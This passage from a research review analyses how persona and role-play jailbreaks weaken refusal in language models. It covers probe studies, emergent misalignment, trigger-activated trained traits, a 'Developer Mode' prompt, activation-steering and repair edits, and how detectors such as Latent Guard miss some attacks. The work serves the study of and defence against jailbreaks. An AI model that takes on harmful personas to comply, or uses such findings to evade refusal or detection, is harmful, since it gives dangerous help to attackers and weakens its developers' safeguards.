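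On Llama 3.3 70B, the falsehoods that the characters believed scored 0.43 after fine-tuning on in-character answers, an increase of only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38 rather than 0. This is unsurprising, since theories that educated people once held sound more plausible than random errors.

### What a prompt changes

A system prompt describing the character was enough to change how the models described themselves. Llama answered every identity question in character, and Qwen 3 8B answered 96.3%. The truth scores barely moved towards the character's view.

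To detect small movements, Sturgeon and colleagues calculated a *protection gap*. This is the change in score for the falsehoods a character believed, minus the change for the falsehoods the character rejected:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

At layer 30 of Llama, the system prompt lowered the average score of every kind of statement, including plain truths. The average fell by 0.91 for believed falsehoods and by 1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.97. "Protection" therefore means that the scores of believed falsehoods fell less, and a positive gap doesn't show that the model began to treat them as true.

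At layer 56, system prompts produced a gap of +0.86, and the gap was positive for all 15 characters. This gap is in the probe's raw units, so it can't be compared with a lift of 0.05. For Qwen, the researchers also report the gap on the rescaled 0–1 scale. On that scale, system prompts produced a gap of only 0.033, and it was positive for nine of the 15 characters.

Part of the gap on Llama may not depend on the character. In another condition, the researchers replaced the system prompt with 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person. The gap at layer 30 was 0.88 with the right person's biography, 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives, and about 0.35 with encyclopaedia facts. Three-quarters of the gap appeared without the right biography, perhaps because any old-fashioned life story makes old-fashioned beliefs seem more fitting. On Qwen, only the right biography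 produced a positive gap.

### What training changes

Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuning. *Persona fine-tuning* trained a model on 300 answers written in character. *Character training* followed a longer method from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which starts from a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview. A second model writes answers that follow the constitution, and training makes the target model prefer these to its own out-of-character answers. The target model then trains on self-descriptions written as the character.

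The third kind uses bad medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The training instructions include no character, so this case serves as a comparison with deliberate role-play.

Two tests of behaviour accompanied the probes. In the first, the researchers inserted a false claim as the model's own earlier statement, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

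| Training | Change in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 (lift) | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 (protection gap) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 (lift) | 56% | 82% |

The truth scores do not all measure the same thing, although they appear to form a steady progression. The figure for character training is a rescaled protection gap, while the other two are direct lifts. The lift for emergent misalignment also comes from different claims, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

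The +0.124 comes from layer 30, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance inside Llama's chat template at layers 24 to 30. The probe worked well at layer 56, where the gap for character training was +0.201, so that is probably the safer figure. Persona fine-tuning produced no comparable gap at that layer.

Even this figure depends on how the probe is calibrated. It comes from a probe retrained on each fine-tuned model. The original model's probe gave a gap of only 0.04, which rose to 0.39 when its 0 and 1 points were reset on the fine-tuned model and its direction was kept. Character training therefore seems to have moved Llama's truth representation towards the character's beliefs, but how far is very uncertain.

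The behavioural difference between persona fine-tuning and character training is much clearer. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended only 14.2% of the character's false beliefs but 64.9% of claims that were true both in the character's time and now, so it was not giving way to every challenge. It often withdrew a claim without leaving the character, which shows that a model can keep talking like Darwin while giving up one of Darwin's beliefs. After character training, it defended most of the character's false beliefs and was more willing to deny modern facts unknown in the character's time.

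The 56% for emergent misalignment is harder to interpret because it covers false claims from all 13 categories in the test, including ordinary factual errors, and the misaligned models defended claims at high rates in every category. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this to a general rigidity, but rigidity alone doesn't explain it, since the misaligned Llama defended true statements just 35% of the time.

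The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with role-play. In a matched comparison on Llama, the researchers used 7,049 examples for each kind of training. Training on answers in the character of Ada Lovelace produced a lift of 0.17 and a defence rate of 3.3%, compared with 0.44 and 45.8% for training on bad medical advice.

A prompt-only jailbreak resembles the system-prompt condition much more than any of these. The models with persona fine-tuning or character training also received the character's system prompt during testing, so their results show what training adds to a prompt. They are therefore a poor guide to how far a prompt alone would move a model.

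### Whether probes follow the character

Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, but a model might treat a claim differently when it makes the claim itself. They report similar results when they scored claims placed in the model's own turn, though someone else had written those claims too.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead used falsehoods that models produced in character. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, half from the default Assistant and half from 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a phlogiston chemist. They then placed both the true and the false answers after the persona's system prompt, so that a probe could not identify the false ones from the prompt alone.

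Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama, a probe trained on plain factual statements scored 0.607, and a version adapted to chat conversations scored 0.885. Some other lie detectors scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the persona's falsehoods as more truthful than the correct answers.

The researchers suspected that the failing probes had partly learned to recognise instruction-following or likely answers, which usually coincide with honesty in training data, so they trained a new probe on examples in which the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly. The new probe scored 0.976 on Llama and stayed above 0.9 on both Gemma models. The models still held information about what the default Assistant would call true while playing a character who denied it.

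This result supports the view that prompted beliefs are shallow. It also suggests caution about Sturgeon and colleagues' probes, which belong to the same family as the one that scored 0.607. They had checked that their probes worked in a chat template, but only on ordinary factual statements, so the check may not carry over to role-play. A small change in score could mean either that the belief did not change or that the probe works poorly when the model is in character.

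Long conversations can produce much larger changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B represented yes-or-no answers during role-play. In one conversation, the model's character discussed its own consciousness, and in another it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. General facts kept roughly the same scores, but scores reversed on questions related to the conversation, so false answers scored as factual and true ones as false.

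The reversal happened even though the researchers had trained the probe to ignore one common kind of reversal, by including conversations in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. The scores swung back and forth as the model took each side of a scripted debate about consciousness, but an openly fictional story had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the model's current role, and they don't think its underlying knowledge has changed.

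The two sets of findings are compatible if role-play mainly affects answers about the subject of the role. They may also differ because Lampinen and colleagues replayed whole conversations in which the model had already spoken in character, while von Klinski and colleagues used single questions. A probe trained to stay accurate when prompts demand wrong answers might still find the original beliefs in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, but nobody appears to have tried it. Until someone does, we can't assume that the changes are as small after a jailbreak that develops over many turns as they are after a system prompt.

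### Prompts that fit a trained trait

Training can also make a model more vulnerable to particular personas. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers that GPT-5 wrote as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating (confidently making things up) assistant. The questions covered ordinary subjects such as health and car maintenance. The researchers then tested *persona-aligned prompts*, which frame a harmful request to suit one of these traits. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave usable help with the harmful request.

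| Trait | Original Llama | Fine-tuned Llama | Original Qwen | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

Ordinary models can still be vulnerable to persona attacks, despite the near-zero rates. Su and colleagues avoided explicit role-play wording, whereas the persona prompts that Lu and colleagues tested usually got harmful answers from ordinary open models. Persona jailbreaks therefore don't depend on a specially trained trait.

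The high rates for the hallucinating models are puzzling if the prompts work by activating malice, since making things up isn't malicious. Fine-tuning may have weakened refusal more generally. The table doesn't include a model fine-tuned on a harmless character, which would have helped to test this.

A second experiment provides evidence against a general loss of refusal, though its models were trained differently. Su and colleagues trained models to show a trait only when a trigger phrase appeared, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 ordinary ones. The models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests without the trigger, but attacks that combined the trigger with a matching prompt succeeded 44% to 95% of the time. A character can therefore stay dormant until something activates it, at least when researchers have deliberately trained it into the model.

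The high projections on the evil direction during successful attacks, described earlier, also came from models altered in these ways. That evidence is correlational and does not show that an ordinary jailbreak activates a hidden character in a model without such training.

### Emergent misalignment may not be a new character

Emergent misalignment may do more than replace the Assistant with a coherent villain. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that it also damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters. If they are right, it is a less useful example of a full change of character to compare with prompted role-play. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, with secure code as a control. Each model then answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes while playing each of 100 ordinary personas.

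The personas gave more extreme answers after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Repeated answers from the same persona also became less consistent. The researchers' consistency measure fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so much of the loss came from fine-tuning itself.

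Costa and Vicente also looked for a change in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They recorded one activation for each of 1,000 persona prompts and calculated how many directions effectively carried the variation between them. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component, this number is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For example, four components with equal variance give 4, while variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52, or about 1.9. Moving every persona the same distance towards evil would leave the number unchanged. At the final layer, the number fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. The effect was small at most other layers.

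The most relevant comparison for jailbreaks is between models prompted to play villains and models trained on insecure code. When the original models played eight toxic personas, such as a corrupt gang enforcer, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code rated both highly when they answered as themselves. Playing a villain therefore didn't reproduce the attitudes of a misaligned model, although eight personas are a small sample and a questionnaire doesn't measure harmful compliance. Costa and Vicente tested no jailbreaks. Their results mainly suggest that the +0.28 lift for emergent misalignment should not be used to predict how much a model will change when it truly adopts a harmful character.

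### Facts and values

The truth-probe results are evidence against a strong version of the claim that role-play changes who a model takes itself to be. A model that took itself to be Darwin in every respect should represent Darwin's false beliefs as true and defend them. Models that were only prompted called themselves Darwin but mostly still treated modern facts as true.

A persona jailbreak requires much less than this, since a criminal character and the Assistant can agree on the facts. Accurate knowledge even makes the character more useful to an attacker, who would get little help from a poisoner who believed in medieval medicine.

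Belief about facts also differs from commitment to values, which truth probes may detect poorly. In the misaligned Llama, probe scores rose by 0.29 for false claims denying atrocities and by 0.27 for claims praising the perpetrators. They rose by only 0.03 for claims endorsing violence and 0.07 for claims endorsing crime, although the model defended false claims at high rates in every category. The model's values may have changed little, or a probe trained on factual statements may not detect a change in moral views. The increases for violence and crime were larger in a misaligned Qwen 2.5 14B, at 0.16 and 0.21.

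Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on moral questions to find an "ethics" direction, which reversed when a user declared an opposite day. They suspect that it partly tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. If a probe like this reverses during a jailbreak, the model may have adopted a villain's values, or it may only be following instructions to play one.

Researchers could adapt Sturgeon and colleagues' design to separate these possibilities. They could give a model a villainous persona and compare its answers on immoral claims that the villain would endorse with its answers on equally immoral claims that the villain would reject. They could then challenge those answers and record whether the model still complied with harmful requests. If the model readily gave up the villain's values but kept complying, its compliance would probably not depend on those values. If commitment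 to a character's values and compliance varied together across characters, persona selection would have better support, but researchers would still need to intervene on the activations to show that one caused the other.

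## Experiments that edit activations to find causes

Researchers can't tell from measurements alone whether leaving the Assistant persona weakens refusal, because a role-play prompt could cause both changes separately. To test this, they keep the prompt fixed and edit the activations directly. If the model's answers then change consistently, the edit must have caused the change.

An edit can restore refusal without reversing the change that weakened it. Suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to more than 3, and each is normally 2. A jailbreak lowers the first signal to 0, so the model complies. Raising the second signal to 4 restores refusal, although the jailbreak never changed that signal. An edit is better evidence of how a jailbreak works when it undoes a change the jailbreak made.

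In the two main studies, edits in the opposite direction made models more willing to comply, by slight to large amounts. General damage from editing therefore can't explain the safer answers described below.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by adding a fixed vector to the activation of every token at one middle layer:

$$h' = h + s\,n\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

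Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $n$ is the average length of an activation in ordinary chats, and $s$ sets the strength. A positive $s$ pushes the model towards the Assistant, and a negative $s$ away from it.

One experiment tested whether the axis affects who a model claims to be. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because models playing them usually still call themselves language models. They combined four prompts for each role with five questions such as "What is your name?" and steered the model away from the Assistant as it answered. Another model then judged whether each answer came from the Assistant or from a human, nonhuman or mystical character.

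All three models took on other identities more often when steered away. Llama did so most readily, and took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones, many with names that sounded like software. Qwen mostly claimed to be human. When a user asked where it came from while it was playing an economist, Qwen normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but when steered it said it was born in São Paulo. When playing a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

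Moving activations along the axis changes a model's account of its own name and origins, so the axis has some influence on self-description. This addresses the doubt that the earlier projections reflected only a character's way of talking. But the axis doesn't determine which character replaces the Assistant, since the same kind of edit produced human characters in one model and software-like beings in another.

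In the jailbreak experiment, Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the Assistant on the 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions described earlier. Harmful answers became significantly less common, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it.

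A study that counted only refusals would have missed most of this improvement. The result also supports persona selection more directly than the correlation between distance and harm does, because the role prompt stayed in place and only the activations changed. However, the Assistant Axis also captures differences in manner, such as grounded versus dramatic, so steering might make a character more cautious without turning it back into the Assistant. Researchers could test this by asking a steered model who it is during a jailbreak.

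Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along axes taken from their chat versions. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often as people in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a spiritual or religious purpose. These speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly draws on helpful human characters the model learned in pre-training, and that associations such as being an AI come later. If they are right, steering a chat model towards the Assistant may work partly by making it sound like a conscientious professional.

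### Repairing the contrast before the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues edited a much smaller part of the computation. They changed activations only at the assistant-start position, so the request's text and activations stayed the same.

Their first edit, called *repair*, targets the loss that their ρ scores measured. At assistant start, let $r$ be the average contrast between harmful and benign requests without role-play, and $\delta$ the contrast with it. Repair adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference to the activations of harmful role-play prompts:

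$$h' = h + \alpha(r - \delta)$$

In the earlier invented example, $r$ was (4, 0) and $\delta$ was (0.5, 0.9), so the difference is (3.5, −0.9). Adding it once restores the contrast to (4, 0).

For requests whose refusal the role-play had removed, repair in selected settings brought refusal to 100% in Llama 3.1 8B across all four wrappers and both benchmarks. The best results were 75.7% to 100% in Gemma 2 9B and 71.1% to 100% in Qwen 2.5 7B, depending on the wrapper and benchmark. Results varied most in Qwen 3 14B, where repair raised the refusal rate on AdvBench by 99.2 points for the red-team wrapper but by only 0.2 for the military one.

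Chowdhury and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they built and tested the directions on the same requests. They also report the best combination of layer and strength for each wrapper, which biases the reported refusal rates upward. Overfitting is unlikely to explain rates near 100%, since each direction is an average over at least a hundred requests. But the rates probably overstate how well a repair chosen in advance would work on new requests.

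The strength of the edit is a more serious problem for the interpretation, because all the best results came from adding at least one and a half times the missing difference. In the example, that would change the contrast to (5.75, −0.45), well beyond its original strength. These results show that activations at assistant start can control refusal, but not that returning them to their ordinary values would be enough to bring back refusal.

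The researchers also applied the repair only to harmful prompts, so the model might have refused either because the repair restored its response to harm or because the repair would make it refuse any prompt.

### Undoing one part of the role-play

In a second set of experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues chose the layers and strengths on one group of requests, checked them on another, and then evaluated them on 258 reserved AdvBench requests without further tuning. The results show that the effects persist under fixed settings, but they aren't a fully independent test because 230 of the reserved requests had appeared in earlier analyses of Llama.

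The edit targets the average effect of one part of the wrapper. To undo the scenario, for example, the researchers averaged the assistant-start activations for prompts with and without it, and shifted the activations of a prompt with the scenario towards the average without it. They added between two and four times the average difference, so "undo" again includes some overshoot. The table gives the change in harmful compliance in percentage points, averaged over the military and red-team wrappers and two layers edited separately:

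| Part undone | Other parts present | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Response instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Response instructions | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | Persona and response instructions | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Response instructions | Persona and scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
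| Persona | Scenario and response instructions | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

When the persona was absent, undoing either of the other two parts lowered harmful compliance in all four models. All eight reductions would remain even if every answer in the "other" category and every uncertain judgment were wrong in the least favourable way. However, the results behind the averages vary widely. For Qwen 3, the average of −13.2 combines results of −45.3, −5.4, −2.3 and +0.4, so most of the effect comes from one layer with one wrapper.

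Undoing the persona had little effect except in Gemma. This doesn't show that the persona acts somewhere other than assistant start, because in these prompts there was often no increase in harmful compliance to undo. Without the edit, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by about 12 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, but lowered it by about 7 in Qwen 2.5 and 9 in Qwen 3. The edit therefore helped most in the model where the persona did most harm, as we would expect if some of the persona's influence passes through the edited activations.

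The personas in these experiments were a colonel in military intelligence and a red-team operator, so the results are weak evidence about personas chosen for their willingness to comply, like those Shah and colleagues used.

Undoing the scenario or the response instructions usually had less effect when the persona was present. This fits the behavioural finding that the parts can partly replace one another. The exception was Gemma, where undoing the scenario cut harmful compliance by about 70 points with or without the persona.

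### What the edits do to harmless requests

An edit that makes a model refuse everything would also eliminate harmful compliance, so Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same edits to the benign counterparts. Undoing the scenario while response instructions were present raised refusal of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama, 87.4 in Gemma, 13.9 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.3 in Qwen 3. The more the edit reduced a model's harmful compliance, the more it increased that model's refusal of benign requests.

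In Llama, the edit raised refusal by 59.2 points on harmful requests and 33.5 points on benign ones, so the edited model still distinguished between them to some extent. In Gemma, it raised refusal by 74.6 points on harmful requests and by even more on benign ones. The edit seems to have made Gemma more likely to refuse requests in general, rather than restoring the influence of a judgment about harm. The result is therefore poor evidence that Gemma still recognised which requests were harmful.

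Some refusals of benign requests are justified, because the wrappers describe attacks and threats, which can lead a model to produce dangerous material that the request didn't ask for. Before any editing, the judge found harmful content in 32.2% to 43.4% of the answers to benign requests. In Gemma, the scenario edit reduced this share from 32.2% to 0.6%.

With the military wrapper and no editing, the judge rated only 9.3% of Gemma's answers to benign requests as useful and 81.8% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After one of the scenario edits, Gemma refused all of these requests, but the judge rated 43.4% of its answers as useful, since a refusal can include helpful alternatives. An increase in refusals can therefore overstate how much help the user loses. The edits were still unselective, and Chowdhury and colleagues present them as ways to study the model, not as defences.

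### Narrowing the cause to a few components

Shifting a whole activation can't show which part of the model produced the change. Chowdhury and colleagues used activation replacement to look for smaller components in Llama 3.1 8B with the red-team wrapper. A model's attention is divided into parallel units called heads, each of which brings in its own information from earlier tokens. The researchers recorded the heads' outputs for a prompt without the scenario, then inserted those outputs while the model processed the same request with the scenario.

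Replacing the outputs of three heads in one layer reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points on the reserved requests, with a 95% interval of 49.6 to 62.6. Replacing random groups of three other heads did not have a comparable effect. The result is fairly robust to grading errors, since at least 145 of the 516 labels would have to change to eliminate it.

The response instructions had their strongest effects in other components. Replacing the output of one MLP reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in a later layer reduced it by 29.5 points. The scenario and the instructions therefore seem to act at least partly through different components, which somewhat supports the idea that a wrapper weakens refusal in more than one way.

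These effects were larger on the 32 requests used to choose the components. The reduction for the scenario heads was 81.2 points on those requests and 56.2 on the reserved ones. The reserved figure is the better estimate. Selecting the strongest of many candidates usually inflates their measured effect, and the researchers had also picked the 32 requests based on the model's unedited answers.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads respond to the difference between acting out a scenario and analysing it. Moving head outputs from an "act out" version of a prompt to an "analyse" version reduced harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But transfers between two differently worded "analyse" versions also changed the results, so the heads may respond partly to particular wording rather than to this distinction.

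The researchers also did not identify a complete pathway from the wrapper to the answer. Holding the later heads at their original outputs did not weaken the effect of replacing the MLP, as it should have if the MLP affected refusal through those heads. On a set of 32 requests, harmful compliance fell by 40.6 points when the researchers replaced only the MLP's output, by 34.4 when they replaced only the heads' outputs, and by 53.1 when they replaced both. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the two separate ones, so their influences overlap. The researchers don't claim that these components cause the low ρ scores at assistant start.

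### Restoring a persona and restoring a refusal

Two research groups made models safer during role-play by editing their activations. Lu and colleagues pushed the models towards their default persona, while Chowdhury and colleagues restored activations associated with refusal.

The first edit mostly led to harmless redirection and the second mostly to refusal. A difference in the questions could explain this more simply than a difference in mechanism. Many questions in the persona dataset are mild enough to have a harmless answer, such as suggesting boycotts in the eco-extremist example, while AdvBench requests are explicitly harmful and harder to answer harmlessly. A model with its Assistant persona fully restored might redirect the first kind of question and refuse the second.

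The edits also differ in which tokens they change. Lu and colleagues changed the activation of every token, so their steering could affect how the model processes the persona, represents the request and writes the answer. Edits at the start of the assistant's turn leave the request's activations unchanged and can affect the answer only through the tokens just before it.

Leaving the Assistant persona may cause the weaker refusal signal at assistant start, or the two changes may contribute to harmful compliance separately. Neither study shows that they are the same mechanism. The studies have no models in common, although both include models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure the Assistant Axis.

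Experiments on a single model could connect the change of persona with the weaker harmful–benign contrast. Researchers could steer the model towards the Assistant during role-play and measure whether the contrast at assistant start recovers. If it did, the change of persona would probably come before the loss of contrast in the causal chain. If harmful answers became rarer but the contrast stayed weak, the steering would be reducing them through a different mechanism. Researchers could also restore the contrast and measure whether the model's projection on the Assistant Axis rises as it answers. They would need to interpret a rise carefully, because the wording of a refusal may be enough to increase the projection.

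### Explanations for individual prompts

Both programmes look for one direction that works across many prompts. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that this can hide differences between attacks. Two jailbreaks might succeed by changing different internal features, and the same jailbreak might work differently for requests about violence than for requests about cyberattacks. The uneven repair results in Qwen 3 partly support this view.

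The LOCA method starts with a harmful request that a model refuses and a jailbreak that gets it answered. It looks for the fewest internal changes that make the jailbreak fail. To make these changes interpretable, LOCA edits features from a sparse autoencoder. Each step changes one feature at one token, copying its value from the refused run.

Trying every possible change would take too long, so LOCA estimates their effects. Let $D$ measure how far the model's prediction for the first token of its answer is from the prediction it made when it refused. For a feature with direction $v$ at token $i$, the estimated change in $D$ is

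$$d(i, v) = \left(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\right)\left((h_i^{\text{refused}} - h_i) \cdot v\right)$$

The first factor is how quickly $D$ changes as the feature gets stronger, and the second is how much stronger the feature was in the refused run. If $D$ falls by 2 for each unit of the feature and the refused run had 1.5 units more, the estimate is −3. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, recalculates the remaining estimates, and repeats.

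Llama 3.1 8B needed about six changes on average to begin a refusal. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 changes. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes in its middle layers. This method intervenes far less than steering every token, and it can identify particular words or punctuation marks where a change matters.

One case study examined a prompt, similar to a persona attack, that told Llama it was operating in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmful requests, at the template token for "assistant". The other weakened a feature that usually responds to requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a concept linked to refusal and also made the request resemble harmless coding. If so, a single attack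 can both weaken the refusal signal and reframe the request, and neither mechanism alone would explain it.

However, the feature labels are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis in an earlier layer, restoring refusal took five changes, the last of which strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions. They suspect they misinterpreted this feature.

It is also unclear whether LOCA reverses what the jailbreak did. The refused request and the jailbreak usually differ in length, so the method needs a rule for matching their tokens. Kumar and Ahuja found that matching the tokens of the request at random worked about as well as their other schemes. They suggest that most tokens of the refused request carry similar safety information. If so, the copied values may supply a general signal to refuse rather than the specific information the jailbreak removed.

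Judging refusal by the first token is especially risky for persona attacks, because some prompts make a model answer twice, first as itself and then in character. The answer opens with a refusal and then complies. In about 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, the successful jailbreak and the refusal began with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also graded complete answers for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA still outperformed the other methods.

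The evidence that causes differ between prompts is incomplete. A method that explains each prompt separately allows the causes to vary, but one detailed example can't show how much they vary. A useful test for persona attacks would keep the character fixed, change the harmful request, and compare the features that LOCA selects. If the same few features appeared each time, a global explanation would be adequate.

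### Following paths between features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied connections between features in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each prompt, they drew a graph in which the nodes are features and the links estimate how strongly one feature influences another. They compared the graphs for 30 pairs of harmless prompts and attacks.

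Their main measure, path rerouting, is how much the strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph change under attack. The strength $A(p)$ of a path is the product of the strengths of its links. The change is

$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{harmless}}(p)|}{A_{\text{harmless}}(p)}$$

averaged over the 20 strongest paths. If a path has links of 0.5 and 0.4, its strength is 0.2. If the attack weakens the second link to 0.1, the path falls to 0.05 and $R$ is 0.75.

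Path rerouting correlated with attack success at 0.461, with a 95% interval of 0.189 to 0.722. The counts of features that the attack weakened or newly activated did not correlate significantly with success. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around safety features instead of switching them off.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. It also has little direct bearing on persona modulation because the model refused every persona prompt in the sample. The successful attacks moved from a harmless topic to a related harmful one. When the researchers tried 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, the graphs had no paths in common and the rerouting measure was zero for all attacks, successful or not.

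Wagle and colleagues tested for causes by switching off the three most strongly activated new features in each successful attack. None of the four answers became a refusal. The researchers suggest that attacks spread their effects over many features, so the remaining ones compensate for those switched off. They also acknowledge that strong activation is a poor guide to causal importance and that the three features made up only about 15% of the new activation.

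This experiment may have failed because of how it chose features, since LOCA succeeded with a few changes. LOCA selects features by their estimated effect on the answer, while Wagle and colleagues selected them by how active they were. LOCA can also strengthen features that were active during the refusal, whereas switching off new features can't restore a signal that the attack suppressed. The two studies used different models and attacks, so a direct comparison would have to apply both selection rules to the same successful jailbreaks.

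## Detecting persona shifts with probes

Detecting an attack is easier than explaining it, because a probe can use any pattern that distinguishes attacks from ordinary chats, even if that pattern isn't what makes the attack work. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's persona has changed.

### What the detector should look for

A developer can train a detector to recognise whether the model is playing a character, whether the request is harmful, or whether the attack will succeed. Suppose a novelist asks a model to voice a villain in a scene with no dangerous information in it. A second user asks plainly how to commit a serious crime, and a third asks the same question within a role-play that gets the model to answer.

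| Detector's target | Novelist's villain | Plain harmful request | Harmful request inside a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | False alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Harmful request | No alarm, unless dark content confuses it | Alarm, though the model would probably refuse | Alarm, if the harm signal survives |
| Successful attack | No alarm | No alarm, if the model refuses | Alarm |

Persona detectors also miss attacks that don't need a persona, such as the one Chowdhury and colleagues tested, which combines a scenario with response instructions.

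Predicting whether an attack will succeed is closest to what a developer wants, but it is the hardest target to train for. Someone has to run each attack and grade the answer, and the labels apply only to the model tested. Activations just before the answer aren't enough by themselves, because a model is about to comply whether it will explain a crime or give a cake recipe. One option is to combine the two scores that Zhao and colleagues developed, raising an alarm when the harm score is high and the refusal score is low. This would still miss attacks that hide the harm, and answers that open with a refusal and then comply.

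### Latent Guard

Latent Guard uses the harm score to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues compute the harmful and harmless averages from 100 requests of each kind. A new prompt's harm score is its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the harmless average, taken over all layers. They flag the prompt if the score is above zero.

If a model had three layers with differences of 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04, the score would be 0.04 and Latent Guard would flag the prompt. The method doesn't require a second model, and it produces a result before the model starts answering.

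Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3:

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful template jailbreaks | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Successful suffix jailbreaks | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
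| Successful persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Plain harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Llama Guard 3 is the same in all three columns, but its jailbreak results differ because each column contains only prompts that worked on that column's target model.

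On Llama 2, Latent Guard did at least as well as Llama Guard 3 in every row, including the harmless requests, so it was not catching more attacks just by flagging more prompts. On Qwen 2, however, it missed almost half of the successful templates. A developer would therefore have to test it separately on each model.

Only the last row measures false alarms. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 21.5% of the requests in that row on Llama 3. These are unusually hard cases because they contain alarming words that had already led the model to refuse, so the rate on ordinary chats is probably much lower.

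Latent Guard may keep working even when a model no longer refuses harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to accept other harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed. However, this training taught the model to comply without giving it a new persona.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo causes a large shift in the activation at the affected token, but the shift fades quickly over the following tokens. Because Latent Guard reads a single token, a typo in the last word of a request could disturb it more than one at the beginning.

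### Detectors trained on jailbreaks

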